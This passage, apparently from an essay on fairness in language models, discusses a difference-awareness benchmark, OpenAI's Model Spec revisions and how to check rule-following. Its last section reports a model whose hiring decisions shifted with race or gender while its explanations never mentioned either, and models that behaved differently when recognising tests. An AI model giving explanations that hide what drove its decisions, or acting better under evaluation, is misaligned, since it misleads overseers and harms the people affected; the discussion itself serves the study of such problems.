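An edit that hides gender may suit a hiring tool, but a tool for doctors may need to account for whether a patient could be pregnant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to cases like this. They reviewed 37 sets of test questions about fairness in language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group the same. Tamkin and colleagues' test, for example, counts a model as biased if its answer about whether to go on a date with someone depends on the person's age or gender.

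Language models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore real differences between groups, without hostility to any of them. In a notorious case, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Claude stated that the American military has the same fitness requirements for men and women.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions have a correct answer that depends on a difference between groups, and for the other half the correct answer is that the groups are alike in the relevant respect. Four sets are about facts, including the law. For example, American civil rights law generally requires a shop that bans headwear to accommodate a job applicant's hijab, but not a baseball cap. The other four are about value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

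Each model gets two scores, *difference awareness* and *contextual awareness*. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%. Its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. This second score falls if the model wrongly picks a group more often. Random guessing gives about 33% on both. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness, however well it did on the older tests.

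Of ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular older tests, at 0.95 or more out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so making models more capable may not be enough to improve difference awareness.

Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of the larger models, including one that Tamkin and colleagues had used successfully. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, after such an instruction, that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences led the models to report differences where there were none. A single general instruction therefore seems unlikely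 to produce fair answers in every context.

The case is strongest for the factual questions, since a wrong statement of the law can mislead a lawyer whatever the lawyer thinks about fairness. The value questions are more open to dispute. One set is about whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit from a particular group, and someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the answers the test counts as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the sets that match their own values and not to average the scores. They suggest using Rawls's principle of doing the most for the worst off to decide when to treat groups differently. That principle could guide a recruitment policy, but it doesn't help with a factual question about fitness standards.

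### Rules written in words

Developers now describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. The overview of OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) gives three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The third goal is an example of the decision-maker's interest that Kasy warned about, although fear of a lawsuit can also motivate a company to prevent discrimination.

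The rules in the Spec have different ranks, and users can override only some of them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Uphold fairness" separately from the user-level rules, which included taking an objective point of view and being willing to present opinions from anywhere on the spectrum. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

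On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and acting with care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). None of the five is called fairness, though unfair treatment could count as a harm or a lack of care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

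OpenAI deliberately leaves many moral questions to the people who use its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

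This approach is close to intent alignment within fixed limits, and it has the same weakness as intent alignment in the bank case. When a recruiter uses a model to screen CVs, the recruiter is in the chain of command but the applicants are not. If the recruiter asks for a shortlist that favours men, faithfulness to the recruiter's intent would be a reason to produce it, so the applicants have to rely on the rules that a user cannot override. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in the new Spec under which GPT should consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, so a model could also warn the recruiter about the consequences.

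According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action. Either approach could lead a model to refuse the recruiter. When rules are ranked, the answer depends on which instruction has priority, and a critic can look for the rule that decided it. An appeal to character relies more on the model's judgement about what a fair person would do. That may help in situations no rule anticipated, but it makes the standard harder for an outsider to check.

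Governments have also begun to write such rules. A US federal order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Neutrality can mean different things for the same prompt. Suppose someone asks whether a company should make a special effort to recruit Black managers, in an occupation where Black people are under-represented. On Wang and colleagues' test, the correct answer would be yes. Under a rule to take an objective point of view, a model would more naturally set out the arguments on each side, unless the user asked for the best case for one side. An official who thinks neutrality rules out taking sides would prefer the second answer, while someone who regards past discrimination as a settled reason for action might call it evasive.

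A model should not be neutral between groups on every subject. If someone asks whether the American military's fitness requirements are the same for men and women, the accurate answer treats the two groups differently. Under a rule that only requires neutrality, the model has to work out for itself when to treat groups differently.

### Checking whether a model follows its rules

Karvonen and Marks's experiment in effect tested written fairness rules, since every prompt contained one. The models broke the rule, but their explanations gave no sign of it. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decisions on 63 CVs changed when only the applicant's race or gender did. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender. An employer could not have found the bias by reading the instructions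 and explanations, only by comparing interview rates.

A developer who states fairness as a value still needs statistics to check whether a model acts on it, and must choose one that fits the task. The gap in interview rates between otherwise identical CVs is a suitable measure for a rule against discrimination in hiring. For a rule about giving accurate legal advice, a gap of zero could indicate failure, and Wang and colleagues' scores would be more useful.

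Measurements can also mislead if a model behaves differently during tests. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. If a model learned to recognise bias tests in a similar way, its scores would overstate how fairly it ordinarily behaves. OpenAI's new Spec addresses a related problem by requiring GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. OpenAI still has to measure whether models follow that rule. An employer can reduce the risk by running name tests with its own job descriptions, instructions and CVs, so that the test is as close as possible to the model's actual work.
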